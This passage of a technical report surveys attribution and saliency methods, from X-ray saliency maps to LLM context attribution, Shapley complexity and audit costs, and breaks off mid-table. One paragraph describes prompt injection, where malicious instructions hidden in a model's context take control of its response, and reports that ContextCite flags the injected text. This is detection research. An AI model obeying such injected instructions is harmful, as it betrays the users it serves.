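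Their alternative replaces the human reader with a second network. For each planted signal, they trained 100 faulty and 100 normal models on simple computer-drawn shapes. The second network learned to distinguish the two kinds using the maps of 70 models of each kind, and they tested it on the maps of the other 30. It classified 80% of the maps correctly when the signal was a small square, 83% when it was a stripe and 72% when it was noise spread over the image, compared with 50% for guessing. It did better on images from the affected class that did not contain the signal, with 84%, 90% and 86% respectively.

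So a fault can leave traces in maps of ordinary images, even if people often can't see them. This counters the claim that such maps contain no warning. But it doesn't yet help the engineer with the knee X-rays, because the second network was trained on 70 models with the same fault. The fault was unknown only in the sense that no person had pointed it out.

### Maps beside radiologists

Doctors could in principle notice that a model is faulty when its map highlights the wrong part of an X-ray. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) tested how well maps locate disease. It compared seven methods on ten conditions, including lung lesions and fluid around the lungs, according to Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*. Grad-CAM fell furthest behind the human benchmark when the signs of disease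 were small or had a complicated shape. Its maps were more accurate when the model was more confident.

Grad-CAM predictably does badly on small signs because its grid is coarse. But like other comparisons with human annotations, this comparison can't separate errors in the map from errors in the model. A doctor who sees a map highlight the wrong place therefore can't tell which of the two is wrong, and may learn to ignore both.

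A more recent paper, *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026), reports a benefit for diagnosis. Three radiologists examined 912 CT images, first without Grad-CAM maps and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and they took about 25% less time. But they always saw the maps on the second reading, so some of the improvement may have come from having seen the images before. A map that points to a tumour can also help a doctor find it without revealing anything about the model's faults.

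### Why the results depend on the task

Other user studies test whether people can predict what a model will do, and Adebayo and colleagues review several of them. In a 2020 study by Ahmed Alqaraawi and others, LRP maps improved people's understanding of an image classifier but were of limited use for predicting its output on new images. In a large 2021 study, Giang Nguyen and others found that maps helped people no more than the most similar training images did. Casper and colleagues cite this study as a case where attributions did worse than examples. Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal found in 2020 that explanations only occasionally helped people predict a model's output.

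Unfaithful maps can't be the whole explanation. In a 2018 experiment by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others, people who saw the exact weights of a linear model that predicted house prices still found it hard to spot its mistakes. Predicting a model's output for a new case requires combining the influence of all that case's features. An attribution for an old case doesn't provide this information, even if every score is correct.

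Finding a shortcut can be much easier, because the person only has to notice that the map highlights something irrelevant, such as a copyright tag beside a horse. A blurred background is harder to notice because a map that highlights the background could mean many things, such as that the network recognises dogs by the grass around them. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that COVIDx, a public collection of COVID-19 X-rays, contained shortcuts in the sharpness and contrast of the images. These are properties of the whole image, so no highlighted region could have identified them. The researchers found them by checking whether networks built to detect one such property could separate positive X-rays from negative ones. Such a test can show that the data contain a shortcut, but not that a particular model uses it.

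To find a fault, a person also has to look at images in which it appears. About a fifth of the horse photographs had the tag, so a person who studied ten random maps had an 89% chance of seeing it at least once. If a feature appears in one image in 3,000, a person who studies 100 random maps has about a 3% chance of seeing it. Sorting the maps of a whole dataset, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did, improves the chance of finding a fault that recurs often enough to form a group, but it cannot reveal one that is missing from the dataset.

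People seem to do better when they can act on an attribution and check the result at once. In 2022, Daniel Ziegler and others gave people scores for the words in a text to help them find changes that would make a language classifier fail. The scores helped because people could use them to choose a word to change, then rerun the classifier to see whether the change had worked. The search still took a lot of human effort, and it covered only texts close to the original.

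## How do these tools work on large language models?

A large language model writes its response one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats with the longer text as input. The methods described so far explain a single number, such as a class score, so an analyst first has to turn the response into a number. Analysts usually use the probability of the whole response, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

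To test how much a response depends on part of a prompt, the analyst removes that part, appends the original response to what is left, and measures the new probability of each response token. Each test takes one forward pass because the model doesn't generate new text. But a prompt can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens, too many to remove one at a time.

### One prompt, several correct attributions

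Suppose a prompt reads "Ana was born in 1990 and turned 10 in 2000. How old does Ana turn in 2024?" and the model responds "Ana was born in 1990. She turns 34." The example adapts one in *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024), and the probabilities are invented.

| Target | Whole prompt | Without the first sentence | Without "in 2024" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ana was born in 1990." | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
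| "She turns 34." | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.19 |
| Whole response | 0.86 | 0.01 | 0.17 |

The prompt's first sentence gives the year of birth, which is needed to work out the age. This sentence has the most influence on the response as a whole but none on "She turns 34", because by then the model can get 1990 from the text it has already written.

The choice of unit matters as much as the choice of target. The prompt's first sentence as a whole strongly influences the output "Ana was born in 1990." But if the features are single words, removing "1990" may change little, because the model can work out the year from "turned 10 in 2000". Removing "2000" changes little either. Both words then score close to zero, as the two scanner marks on the X-ray did.

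The analyst also has to decide whether a citation should identify a source that caused a statement or one that supports it, a distinction Cohen-Wang and colleagues make. If a model misreads a sentence and writes something false, that sentence caused the statement but doesn't support it. If the model learned a fact in training, a document that confirms the fact supports the statement but may have had no influence on it. Attribution methods are used to find causes, while the citations that many chatbots print are meant to show support.

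### The debate over attention weights

A transformer's attention weights look like attributions. Each layer has several attention heads. For every token it processes, a head assigns weights that add up to 1 to the tokens it can draw on, then uses the weights to average those tokens' value vectors, which hold the information each token passes on.

A token with a large attention weight doesn't necessarily have a large influence. If an attention head gives weights of 0.9 and 0.1 to two tokens with values of 0 and 10, its output is 1, all of it from the token with the smaller weight.

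In 2019, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace argued in a widely discussed paper that attention is not explanation. They studied recurrent networks, such as LSTMs. According to *Improving Prediction Performance and Model Interpretability through Attention Mechanisms* (2023), they first found that attention weights did not necessarily correlate strongly with gradients. In a second experiment, they often found very different weights that left the prediction almost unchanged. They concluded that the original weights could not explain the prediction.

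Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that this search had detached the weights from the rest of the network. In a real network, the same parameters compute all the weights, so training might never produce the substitutes. The substitutes also performed less reliably than the learned weights, according to *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022). Wiegreffe and Pinter added that attention could be *an* explanation without being the only one. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) uses this argument to defend its own reliance on attention.

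The reply showed that Jain and Wallace had not ruled out attention as an explanation, but it did not show that attention weights are faithful. A more direct test is to remove a highly weighted part of the prompt and see whether the response changes. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran this test with weights averaged over all heads, attention did nearly as well as their own method on Llama-3-8B but badly on Phi-3-mini.

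*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) measured attention in models that were told not to use a particular word. In the cases where the word was hardest to avoid, average attention to it in the instruction was nearly the same whether the model used the word (0.011) or avoided it (0.012). Attention to "Do not" was 0.006 either way. These figures are averages over heads and layers, so they could hide differences between individual heads.

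### ContextCite removes sources at random

ContextCite applies LIME's idea of fitting a simple surrogate model to text generation. It divides the context (the documents or other material supplied with a question) into sources, usually sentences, and then follows these steps:

1. Draw random masks, each of which keeps every source with a probability of one half and deletes the rest.
2. For each mask, run the model on the shortened context and record the probability *p* of the original response, or of one chosen statement in it.
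3. Convert each probability to log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is called a logit.
4. Use Lasso to predict the logit from which sources were present. The regression weights are the attribution.

A linear formula suits the logit better than the probability. If one source raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.9, a second one can't add another 0.4. Two equal increases in the logit take the probability from 0.5 to 0.9 and then to 0.988.

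In one example, 32 masks were enough for a context of 98 sentences. Ordinary regression would need at least as many masks as sources, but Lasso can work with fewer when only a few sources matter. The number it needs grows with *k* × log(*d*), where *d* is the number of sources and *k* is the number that matter. With the same *k*, a context of 9,800 sentences would need only about twice as many masks as one of 98.

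Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on summarizing news and on answering questions, some about Wikipedia articles and some that required combining several documents, with up to 1,000 examples of each task. They removed the highest-scoring sources and measured how far the response's probability fell. They also checked whether the scores predicted the effects of random deletions. With 32 masks, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, average attention, gradients and a measure of similarity in meaning. The random-deletion test somewhat favours ContextCite, because it also fits its scores to random deletions.

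ContextCite was also tested on prompt injection, an attack that hides malicious instructions in the context to take control of the response. The method ranked the malicious text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. This is a relatively easy case, since a successful attack depends mainly on one passage.

ContextCite does worse when many sources repeat the same information. Suppose ten sentences state a fact and any one of them is enough for the model to produce its response. A mask reveals their influence only if it deletes all ten, which happens once in 1,024 masks on average. With 32 masks, the chance that at least one deletes all ten is about 3%, and otherwise all ten sentences will probably score close to zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest keeping a few masks out of the regression to check its predictions, but that would not help here because those masks would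 almost certainly not delete all ten sentences either.

Deleting a sentence can also change the meaning of its neighbours. In "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco," deleting the second sentence makes "he" refer to John.

### AT2 learns which attention heads to trust

ContextCite needs new masks for every response, which makes attribution with 32 masks about 32 times as expensive as generating the response. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, reduce this cost by using masks only during training. Their method, AT2, gives each source a weighted sum of the attention it receives:

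score of a source = Σ over all heads of *θ*_h × (attention from head *h* to the source)

Each attention head has one coefficient *θ*_h, the same for every prompt. To learn the coefficients, the researchers took 2,000 examples, hid random tokens 32 times in each, and adjusted the coefficients until the scores predicted how the response's probability changed. This took about 64,000 forward passes. Attributing a new response requires only its attention weights.

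The method helps because different attention heads focus on different words. The researchers gave Phi-3.5-mini an account of an American football game and asked for the length of one player's shortest field goal. When the model answered, one head gave high weights to the distances of the player's three field goals, while others focused on seemingly unrelated words. The average weight across all heads was highest for a word with no obvious connection to the answer.

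AT2 performed about as well on news summaries and three sets of questions as using many masks to fit a new surrogate to each response. It also beat gradients and average attention, including on Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did poorly. Coefficients learned from a general dataset worked about as well as those learned from the task itself. Once trained, AT2 took less than half the time of a single forward pass.

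These results suggest that attention weights contain useful information about influence, but that an analyst needs masking experiments to find out which heads provide it. The coefficients apply to only one model, and an auditor can't use them without access to its attention weights.

### AttnLRP passes relevance through attention

*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) proposed new rules that extend layer-wise relevance propagation to attention. Suppose an attention head gives two tokens weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and their values are 5 and 10. The head's output is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 6, and we can take its relevance to be 6 too.

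An earlier method, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as fixed and passes all the relevance to the values, which receive 4 and 2. AttnLRP splits each part equally between the weight and the value, so the weights receive 2 and 1, and the values receive the same.

The weights' share then goes back through the softmax, the function that turns raw scores into weights that add up to 1. The rule is

relevance of a raw score = raw score × (relevance of its weight − weight × total relevance of all the weights)

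Raw scores of 1.39 and 0 produce weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The first raw score receives a relevance of 1.39 × (2 − 0.8 × 3), or about −0.55, and the second receives 0. The first relevance is negative because more attention to the first token would leave less for the second, which has the larger value. The method then divides each raw score's relevance equally between the two vectors whose product gave that score.

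*AttnLRP* requires about as much computation as one backward pass. In tests on three language models and on vision transformers, Achtibat and colleagues found it more faithful than the alternatives.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found that AttnLRP's equal split makes the scores depend on the order of multiplication. For 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, the inputs receive 6, 6 and 12 if the network computes (2 × 3) × 4, but 12, 6 and 6 if it computes 2 × (3 × 4). AttnLRP therefore violates implementation invariance, as DeepLIFT does.

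In tests on BERT with film reviews, CP-LRP agreed with leave-one-out better than AttnLRP did, although AttnLRP had done better on insertion and deletion scores. This doesn't settle which is more faithful, because leave-one-out misses redundant words. *Revisiting LRP* points out that earlier versions of relevance propagation for transformers ignored the part of the network that encodes each token's position.

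Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design*, used AttnLRP to study prompts that ask a model to write an optimization program. They averaged the scores over the program's tokens, excluding the rest of the response. The example code in the prompt and the instructions about what to do with it had the most influence. They then gave models established algorithms as examples, and this approach had the best average rank in five of six comparisons with more complex methods. The result is consistent with the attribution scores but doesn't test them individually.

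### Attribution from probabilities

AT2 and AttnLRP both need access to the inside of the model. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, published in May, use only the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens. Their score for a prompt token is

log [P(response given the prompt) / P(response given the prompt with this token unknown)]

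They calculate the second probability by putting each token in the vocabulary in that position and averaging the response's probabilities, weighted by how likely each token is given the rest of the prompt. Suppose the response has a probability of 0.8 with the original token, and the only plausible alternative gives it 0.4. If the rest of the prompt makes the original 25% likely and the alternative 75% likely, the average is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.5. The score is log(0.8/0.5), or 0.47. If the alternative gave the response a probability of 0.9 instead, the score would be −0.09.

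The replacements have to be consistent with the rest of the prompt. If the rest of the prompt fully determines a token, the only consistent replacement is the token itself, so it scores zero even if the model relies on it.

Shilpika and colleagues tested eight small models, the largest with about 1.7 billion parameters, on seven prompts. In one prompt, the word "Passage" introduced a sentence about the Cassini space probe. A Llama model answered correctly but in garbled text. The second half of "Passage" had a negative score, and the model's probabilities favoured an ending that suggested "Sentence". When they replaced "Passage" with "Sentence", the model gave a clear answer.

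On six of the models, the method usually beat or came close to five other methods on infidelity, deletion, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The comparison used seven prompts, which is too few for a reliable ranking. The method is slow because it tries every token in the vocabulary at every position. The researchers suggest trying only the most likely tokens.

### When only the text is visible

Some commercial models return text without probabilities. For such models, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues train two small networks on a model's prompts and responses (*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, August 2026). The first learns to distinguish real pairs of prompts and responses from mismatched ones. The second learns to select prompt sentences so that the first network rates those selected as a good match for a chosen response sentence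 and those left out as a bad match. Once trained, the second network needs no further queries to the language model.

To test faithfulness, the researchers asked two models to write biographies from lists of facts. They then ran each model on only the selected facts, and again on only the remaining ones. The score is how well the text written from the selected facts supports the original sentence, minus how well the text written from the remaining facts does. A higher score indicates greater faithfulness. A second version of the score uses the probability of the original sentence instead.

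| Method | Llama, support | Gemma, support | Llama, probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained networks | 0.108 | 0.228 | 0.124 |
| The model's own explanation | 0.066 | 0.289 | −0.147 |
| LIME, adapted to text alone | 0.131 | 0.250 | 0.421 |
| Matching similar words | 0.060 | 0.180 | 0.725 |
| Random selection | −0.244 | −0.283 | −0.180 |

Rezaee and colleagues write that their method beats the models' own explanations, but Gemma's own explanation did better on the first score. Simple word matching did by far the best on the probability score, probably because these biographies repeat much of the wording of the facts. The scores are also harder to compare because the methods could select different numbers of sentences, and a method that selected the entire prompt would do well.

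The main advantage of the trained networks is that they need fewer queries than LIME beyond 20 prompts. LIME needed 1,000 queries for each prompt, while the networks needed 20,000 in total. But the networks learn which sentences usually go together and never test the model on the prompt in question. They could easily miss unusual influences, such as a rare phrase that changes the model's behaviour, which an auditor may care about most.

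Rezaee and colleagues also compared their selections with those of other language models. *DMDINTEL* (Joshi, Mukherjee and Utyuzhnikov, 2026) similarly evaluates word scores by how well they match GPT-4.1's word ranking. Such comparisons measure plausibility, because another model's choices or rankings are not evidence of what influenced the model being explained.

### When the model reasons before it answers

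Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the prompt can influence the answer both directly and through the reasoning. Because the usual attribution methods keep the generated text fixed, they measure only the direct influence.

Suppose a lender's model receives an applicant's income, payment record and postcode. It writes "This area has many defaults, so the risk is high" and then "Refuse". If an auditor deletes the postcode but keeps the reasoning, the probability of "Refuse" barely changes, so the postcode scores close to zero even though it may have caused the refusal by prompting that reasoning.

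One solution is to trace the influence in two steps. The auditor first attributes the answer to the sentences of the reasoning, then attributes the most influential sentence to the prompt. This can reveal influences that the reasoning doesn't mention. If the model had written "The income looks unstable" and this sentence depended mostly on the postcode, the second step could show it. The model's own explanation would be weaker evidence because, as Rezaee and colleagues point out, it comes from the same process that the auditor is trying to check.

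Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry tested the first step, which they call thought attribution, on a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters. They used questions about written passages and about opinions on global issues. AT2 again did about as well as fitting a surrogate with many masks. The test hid parts of the reasoning and measured the probability of the original answer, so it did not measure how the prompt influenced the reasoning.

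The other solution is to remove the postcode and let the model write new reasoning and a new answer. This measures the postcode's total effect on the answer, but the model may reason differently each time, so the auditor has to repeat the test. If the model rejected the application 80 times out of 100 with the postcode and 30 times out of 100 without it, the difference would be 50 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 12. Testing one feature of one application this way takes 200 complete responses, and it doesn't show which part of the reasoning led the postcode to affect the answer.

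A low score for a sentence in the model's reasoning may mean that the model would have given the same answer without it, or only that the reasoning makes the same point elsewhere. A high score shows that the answer depends on the sentence, but the model may not have used it the way its words suggest.

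## How quickly have the tools become cheaper and more accurate?

Since 2018, researchers have reduced the computation needed for some kinds of attribution by a factor of tens or hundreds. Progress in accuracy is harder to establish because it depends on the test. On some tests, methods from 2017 or earlier still match the newest ones.

### What 1,000 features cost

Suppose an auditor wants a score for each of the 1,000 words in a prompt, and one forward pass of the model takes a tenth of a second. As a rule of thumb, a backward pass takes about twice as long as a forward pass.

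| Method | Runs of the model | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 forward, 1 backward | 0.3 seconds |
| Integrated Gradients, 50 points | 50 forward, 50 backward | 15 seconds |
| Leave-one-out | 1,001 forward | 1 minute 40 seconds |
| Sampling with 5,000 masks | 5,000 forward | 8 minutes |
| Exact Shapley values | 2^1000 forward | about 10^300 seconds |

All but the last of these computations take little time for one prompt. For 10,000 prompts, the gradient takes 50 minutes and leave-one-out takes nearly 12 days. Computing exact Shapley values requires the model's output for every subset of features. With 20 features, that takes about a million runs, or 29 hours, and each additional feature doubles the time.

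### Why exact Shapley values are hard to compute

An algorithm might be able to compute Shapley values without trying every subset. In *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020) worked out when this is possible. They proved that, if the features are independent, computing the Shapley values is exactly as hard as computing the model's expected output (its average over all possible inputs).

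One half of the proof is short. The scores add up to the output minus the expected output, so anyone who has the scores can work out the expected output. The other half uses the fact that the Shapley formula weights a subset only by its size. It therefore needs one total for each size, not a separate value for every subset. Take *n* features that are each 0 or 1, an input in which all of them are 1, and let *v*_k be the sum of the expected outputs over all ways of fixing *k* features at 1. If we raise each feature's probability of being 1 from *p* to (*p* + *z*)/(1 + *z*) and call the new expected output E_z, then

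(1 + *z*)^*n* × E_z = *v*₀ + *v*₁*z* + *v*₂*z*² + … + *v*_n*z*^*n*

For *f* = *x*₁ × *x*₂ with both probabilities at ½, the left side is (½ + *z*)², or ¼ + *z* + *z*², so the totals are ¼ with nothing fixed, 1 with one feature fixed (½ for each of the two choices) and 1 with both fixed. In general there are *n* + 1 unknown totals, so *n* + 1 different values of *z* give enough equations to find them. For one feature out of 1,000, the method uses 2,000 expected outputs instead of 2^1000 masks.

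This only helps if the expected output is easy to compute. For a linear formula, we can insert the average of each feature. For a decision tree, we can add up the leaves, each weighted by the probability of reaching it. But Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that the problem is #P-hard for logistic regression, which passes a linear formula through an S-shaped curve. That makes it at least as hard as counting the solutions of any logical formula, and every known algorithm for doing that takes exponential time in the worst case. The problem is also #P-hard for neural networks with sigmoid functions. Even linear regression can become hard if the features depend on one another and the analyst fills gaps with values consistent with the known features.

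Shapley values can be hard even to approximate. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2021) showed this in *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* for rules of the form "(A and B) or (C and D)". Under widely believed assumptions, no efficient algorithm can estimate every Shapley value of such rules to within a chosen percentage, or reliably determine which of two features has the higher score. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) extended the hardness results to neural networks with a fixed baseline, the simplest version of the problem, in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*.

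These worst-case results rule out a fast algorithm that works for every network, but a particular trained network may be easier. They also don't rule out fast estimates with an absolute margin of error. If the output lies between 0 and 1, a standard statistical bound shows that about 74,000 random orders are enough to estimate one feature's Shapley value to within 0.01 at least 95% of the time, however many features there are. At two runs per order, this takes about four hours on the auditor's machine. But a margin of 0.01 is too large for a feature whose true score is 0.0001, and ranking two features with nearly equal scores can take far more samples.

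### Trees became fast first

Decision trees are the main practical exception. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) introduced the algorithm now called TreeSHAP. It moves down each tree and tracks the proportion of all feature subsets that would reach each leaf, so it handles all the subsets at once. Its running time grows with *TLD*², where *T* is the number of trees, *L* the number of leaves per tree and *D* the depth. For 1,000 trees with 64 leaves and a depth of 6, that is about 2.3 million basic steps, whether the table has 20 columns or 1,000.

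When a feature is missing, TreeSHAP follows both branches of any split on that feature and weights them by how many training cases went each way. This gives exact results under that rule, but its inventors had intended to fill in missing features with values consistent with the known ones, and for that it is not exact. Van den Broeck and colleagues showed that no repair could make it both exact in that sense and fast, unless problems widely believed to be intractable can be solved quickly. Marzouk and colleagues add that where fast, exact calculation is possible, it extends to sets of trees whose outputs are added together, but not to those that return only the winning class.

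Later work made attribution for decision trees still faster. Filling in missing feature values from the overall data can require comparing every case with every background case. Nadel and Wettenstein (2025), in *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic*, made the running time grow with the sum of the number of cases and the number of background cases instead of their product. With 3 million cases, 5 million background cases and 127 features, their program took 162 seconds on an ordinary processor and 16 seconds on a graphics chip. The best earlier method took 44 minutes.

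Two papers from May 2026 report further gains in speed. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* was faster than TreeSHAP on all 12 of its benchmarks, with a median speedup of 3.8 times on ordinary processors and a smallest speedup of 1.06 times. *QuadraSHAP* then beat the graphics-chip version of that program in 17 of 18 tests, by an average factor of 5.5. An auditor of a tree-based credit model can now compute these scores for every customer, so computing time is no longer a good reason to examine only a sample.

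### Cheaper attributions for networks

Neural networks have no such exact shortcut, so researchers have looked for approximations that need less compute. In *FastSHAP*, Jethani, Sudarshan and Covert (2021) trained a second network, called an explainer, to output all the Shapley values of an input in one forward pass. They trained it with the same weighted regression that KernelSHAP solves separately for each input, and report that it was orders of magnitude faster than methods that compute each input's values from scratch.

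A learned explainer moves most of the computation into training. AT2 does the same. It uses 64,000 passes in training and saves about 32 per response, so it reduces total computation only after roughly 2,000 responses. An auditor with a few disputed cases would save nothing by training one. A learned explainer may also give an unusual case a typical explanation, because it never tests the original network on that case.

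For long documents, Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, made leave-one-out more than 300 times faster by combining three techniques:

- Caching: when the model reads a text with one sentence missing, everything before the gap is the same as in the full text, so the program reuses those calculations. This saves about half the work in theory, and made the program 1.6 times as fast in practice.
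- Grouping: the program removes whole paragraphs first, then tests single sentences only in the paragraphs that mattered most. With 1,000 sentences in paragraphs of ten, it needs 100 runs on the long text and a few on a short one, about a tenth of the work.
- A smaller model: the program measures how removing a sentence changes the probability that a small model from the same family gives to the large model's response. Scores from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.94 with those from one with 70 billion, and even a model with 1 billion reached 0.88.

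At its fastest, the combination computed the attribution 30 times faster than the large model could write the response. It still approximates leave-one-out, so if two paragraphs state the same fact, the program may discard both before testing any sentences.

Using a smaller model is the bigger concern for an audit, because it might not share a quirk that the large model picked up in training. Models from one family do tend to agree on which sentence answers a question about an encyclopedia article. Liu and colleagues found that the fast scores matched people's annotations of the relevant sentences better than they matched the large model's own scores. This suggests that the shortcuts are better at preserving a sentence's relevance to the question than the large model's peculiarities. They also tried using the small model only to choose ten candidate sentences, which the large model then scored.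 With the 8-billion-parameter model, this kept 85% of the sentences that stood out in the full calculation.

### SPEX finds features that act together

All these methods give one score per feature. Consider a film review with the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", an example from Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*. Suppose a classifier responds like this:

| Words masked | Output |
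|---|---|
| None | +1 |
| "never" | −1 |
| "fails" | −1 |
| Both | +1 |

Leave-one-out gives each word +2, and the Shapley values are both 0. Neither result reveals that the two words cancel each other's negative meaning.

SPEX, published in February 2025, describes the output with a Fourier representation, a sum with one term for each possible group of features:

output = Σ over all groups *g* of *F*(*g*) × (−1)^(number of features in *g* that are masked)

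The coefficient *F*(*g*) measures how strongly the members of the group act together. The example needs only one term, with a coefficient of 1 for the group "never" and "fails".

Earlier methods for scoring interactions listed every group up to a certain size and estimated all their scores. With 20 features there are about 22,000 groups of up to five, but with 1,000 features there are more than 8 trillion, so these methods stopped being practical at about 20 features. SPEX assumes that only a few coefficients are large and searches for those:

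1. Give each word a random selection of eight imaginary switches. For each of the 256 possible settings of the switches, mask every word that has an odd number of its own switches on, and run the model.
2. Apply a Fourier transform to the 256 outputs. The result is 256 numbers, each of which is the sum of the coefficients of many groups. Since most coefficients are close to zero, some of these sums contain just one large coefficient.
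3. To find out which group it belongs to, choose a set of words, reverse their masking in all 256 texts and run the model again. The sum changes sign if the group contains an odd number of the chosen words. Each repetition therefore answers one yes-or-no question about the group's members.
4. Repeat the procedure with two more random selections of switches. Groups that shared a sum the first time will probably separate, and coefficients already found help to untangle the remaining sums.
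5. Add up the terms found. The result is a surrogate model, from which simple formulas give Shapley values or interaction scores.

Ten yes-or-no answers can identify one word among 1,000, because 2^10 is 1,024. Identifying a group of five words takes about 50 answers. SPEX chooses its questions using an error-correcting code, which engineers developed for sending messages over noisy lines. For 1,000 words, it needs 3 × 256 × 50, or about 38,000, runs. These take just over an hour on the auditor's machine, or less if they are done in parallel, which is possible because SPEX fixes all the masks in advance.

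Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews and two sets of questions about texts. For long inputs, its surrogate predicted the model's output under new random masks up to 20% better than methods that give each feature a single score. They also used it to study GPT-4o mini's answers to an altered trolley problem, in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model got this wrong 92% of the time. SHAP attributed the error mostly to the word "trolley". With SPEX, they found that both uses of "trolley", together with "pulling" and "lever", pushed the model towards the wrong answer, which suggests that the model was recalling the original puzzle.

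SPEX fails when there are many important coefficients and each is small. If either of two scanner marks is enough for a network to predict pneumonia, the coefficients for each mark and for the pair are all ¼ in size, which is easy to detect. But if any one of ten sentences is enough to produce a response, the influence is spread over 1,023 groups of sentences, each with a coefficient of only 1/1,024. SPEX would probably miss all ten sentences, as ContextCite does with its 32 masks.

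### ProxySPEX needs fewer runs

Three months later, *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of runs by using a second regularity. When a group of features has a large coefficient, the smaller groups formed by dropping one member usually have large coefficients too. This held more than 80% of the time in samples from two tasks.

Decision trees are good at learning such patterns because they add one feature at a time. ProxySPEX runs the model on randomly masked inputs, trains a set of trees to predict the outputs, and computes the Fourier coefficients directly from the trees. In two tests, about 200 coefficients were enough to preserve the trees' accuracy. ProxySPEX can then refit those coefficients to the model's original outputs.

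ProxySPEX matched SPEX's faithfulness with about a tenth as many model runs, or roughly 2,000 instead of 20,000 for 100 features. The saving in time was smaller, about threefold for a small language model and fivefold for a larger model that matches images with captions, because ProxySPEX's own calculations take longer. The saving in time should be closer to the saving in runs for large models, where each run takes longer. Very long inputs still need many runs. Butler and colleagues increased the number of masks in proportion to *n* × log₂(*n*), and even their smallest setting would require about 20,000 runs for 1,000 features.

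The method can also fail when its assumption doesn't hold. In the "never fails" table, neither word has a coefficient of its own, so splitting on either one first doesn't improve the predictions of a tree that adds one feature at a time. Real reviews are rarely balanced this perfectly, but an auditor looking for a deliberately hidden rule can't rely on the imbalance.

### Do falling AI prices help?

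Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other estimates ranging from about threefold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the level of performance. If the cost of attribution fell as fast, even 38,000 runs would soon cost very little.

But these figures track the price of a fixed *capability*, and much of the fall comes from replacing an old model with a smaller or more efficient one that scores as well. An auditor can't make that switch, because the audit has to run the model that made the decisions. Better chips do make that model cheaper to run. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that AI chips' performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023. At that rate, an audit that costs $1,000 today would cost about $300 in three years. If the cost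 fell 13-fold a year, the same audit would cost less than 50 cents after three years. More efficient software could lower the cost faster than better chips alone.

If the developer switches to a cheaper model, attributions become cheaper too, but they describe the new model, so the auditor has to start again. Longer prompts make attributions more expensive. Leave-one-out needs one run per sentence, and each run processes the whole text, so doubling a document's length roughly quadruples the computation, enough to offset about three and a half years of progress in chips.

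### Old and new methods on the same language model

In March 2026, *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues) compared a new method, LTP, with older ones on Llama-3.1-8B. LTP starts with the direction inside the network that raises the score of the chosen token and carries it back through the layers to the input. Like AttnLRP, it gives the attention weights a share of the credit. It takes one forward and one backward pass, as a plain gradient does.

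The test combines forms of sufficiency and comprehensiveness, replacing removed tokens with zeros. The score is how much of the correct answer's probability is left when only the highest-ranked tokens are kept, minus how much is left when they are removed, so higher is better.

| Method | Completing facts | Questions about a text | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
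| Plain gradient | 10.8 | −3.3 | 0.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Average attention | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| DePass (2025) | 16.3 | 59.2 | −15.8 |
| LTP (2026) | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |

LTP beat Integrated Gradients by 13 to 19 points with a fraction of the compute. It also beat average attention by a wide margin on facts and reviews, but by only 2.4 points on questions about a text. On that task, removing the tokens with the most attention did slightly more damage than removing the tokens LTP ranked highest. Average attention is still an unsafe default because it did badly on another model, Phi-3-mini.

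Newer methods are not always better. DePass appeared eight years after Integrated Gradients but did worse on two of the three tasks. Jantsch and colleagues think LTP does well on reviews because it can collect evidence spread over many words. Their table omits AttnLRP, ContextCite and AT2, so it shows progress since 2017 but not that LTP is the best method now available. The zeroed texts are also off-distribution.

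### Old and new methods on the same image model

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026), from May, makes a similar comparison on a vision transformer, using 565 photographs. Its new method treats the backward pass as a game in which two players choose routes through the network. One version of the game reproduces a form of LRP exactly, and changing the rules of the game gives new variants. These are some of the results, with each method's settings chosen to do well at locating objects:

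| Method | Attribution inside the object | Pointing game | Output left as pixels are removed | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
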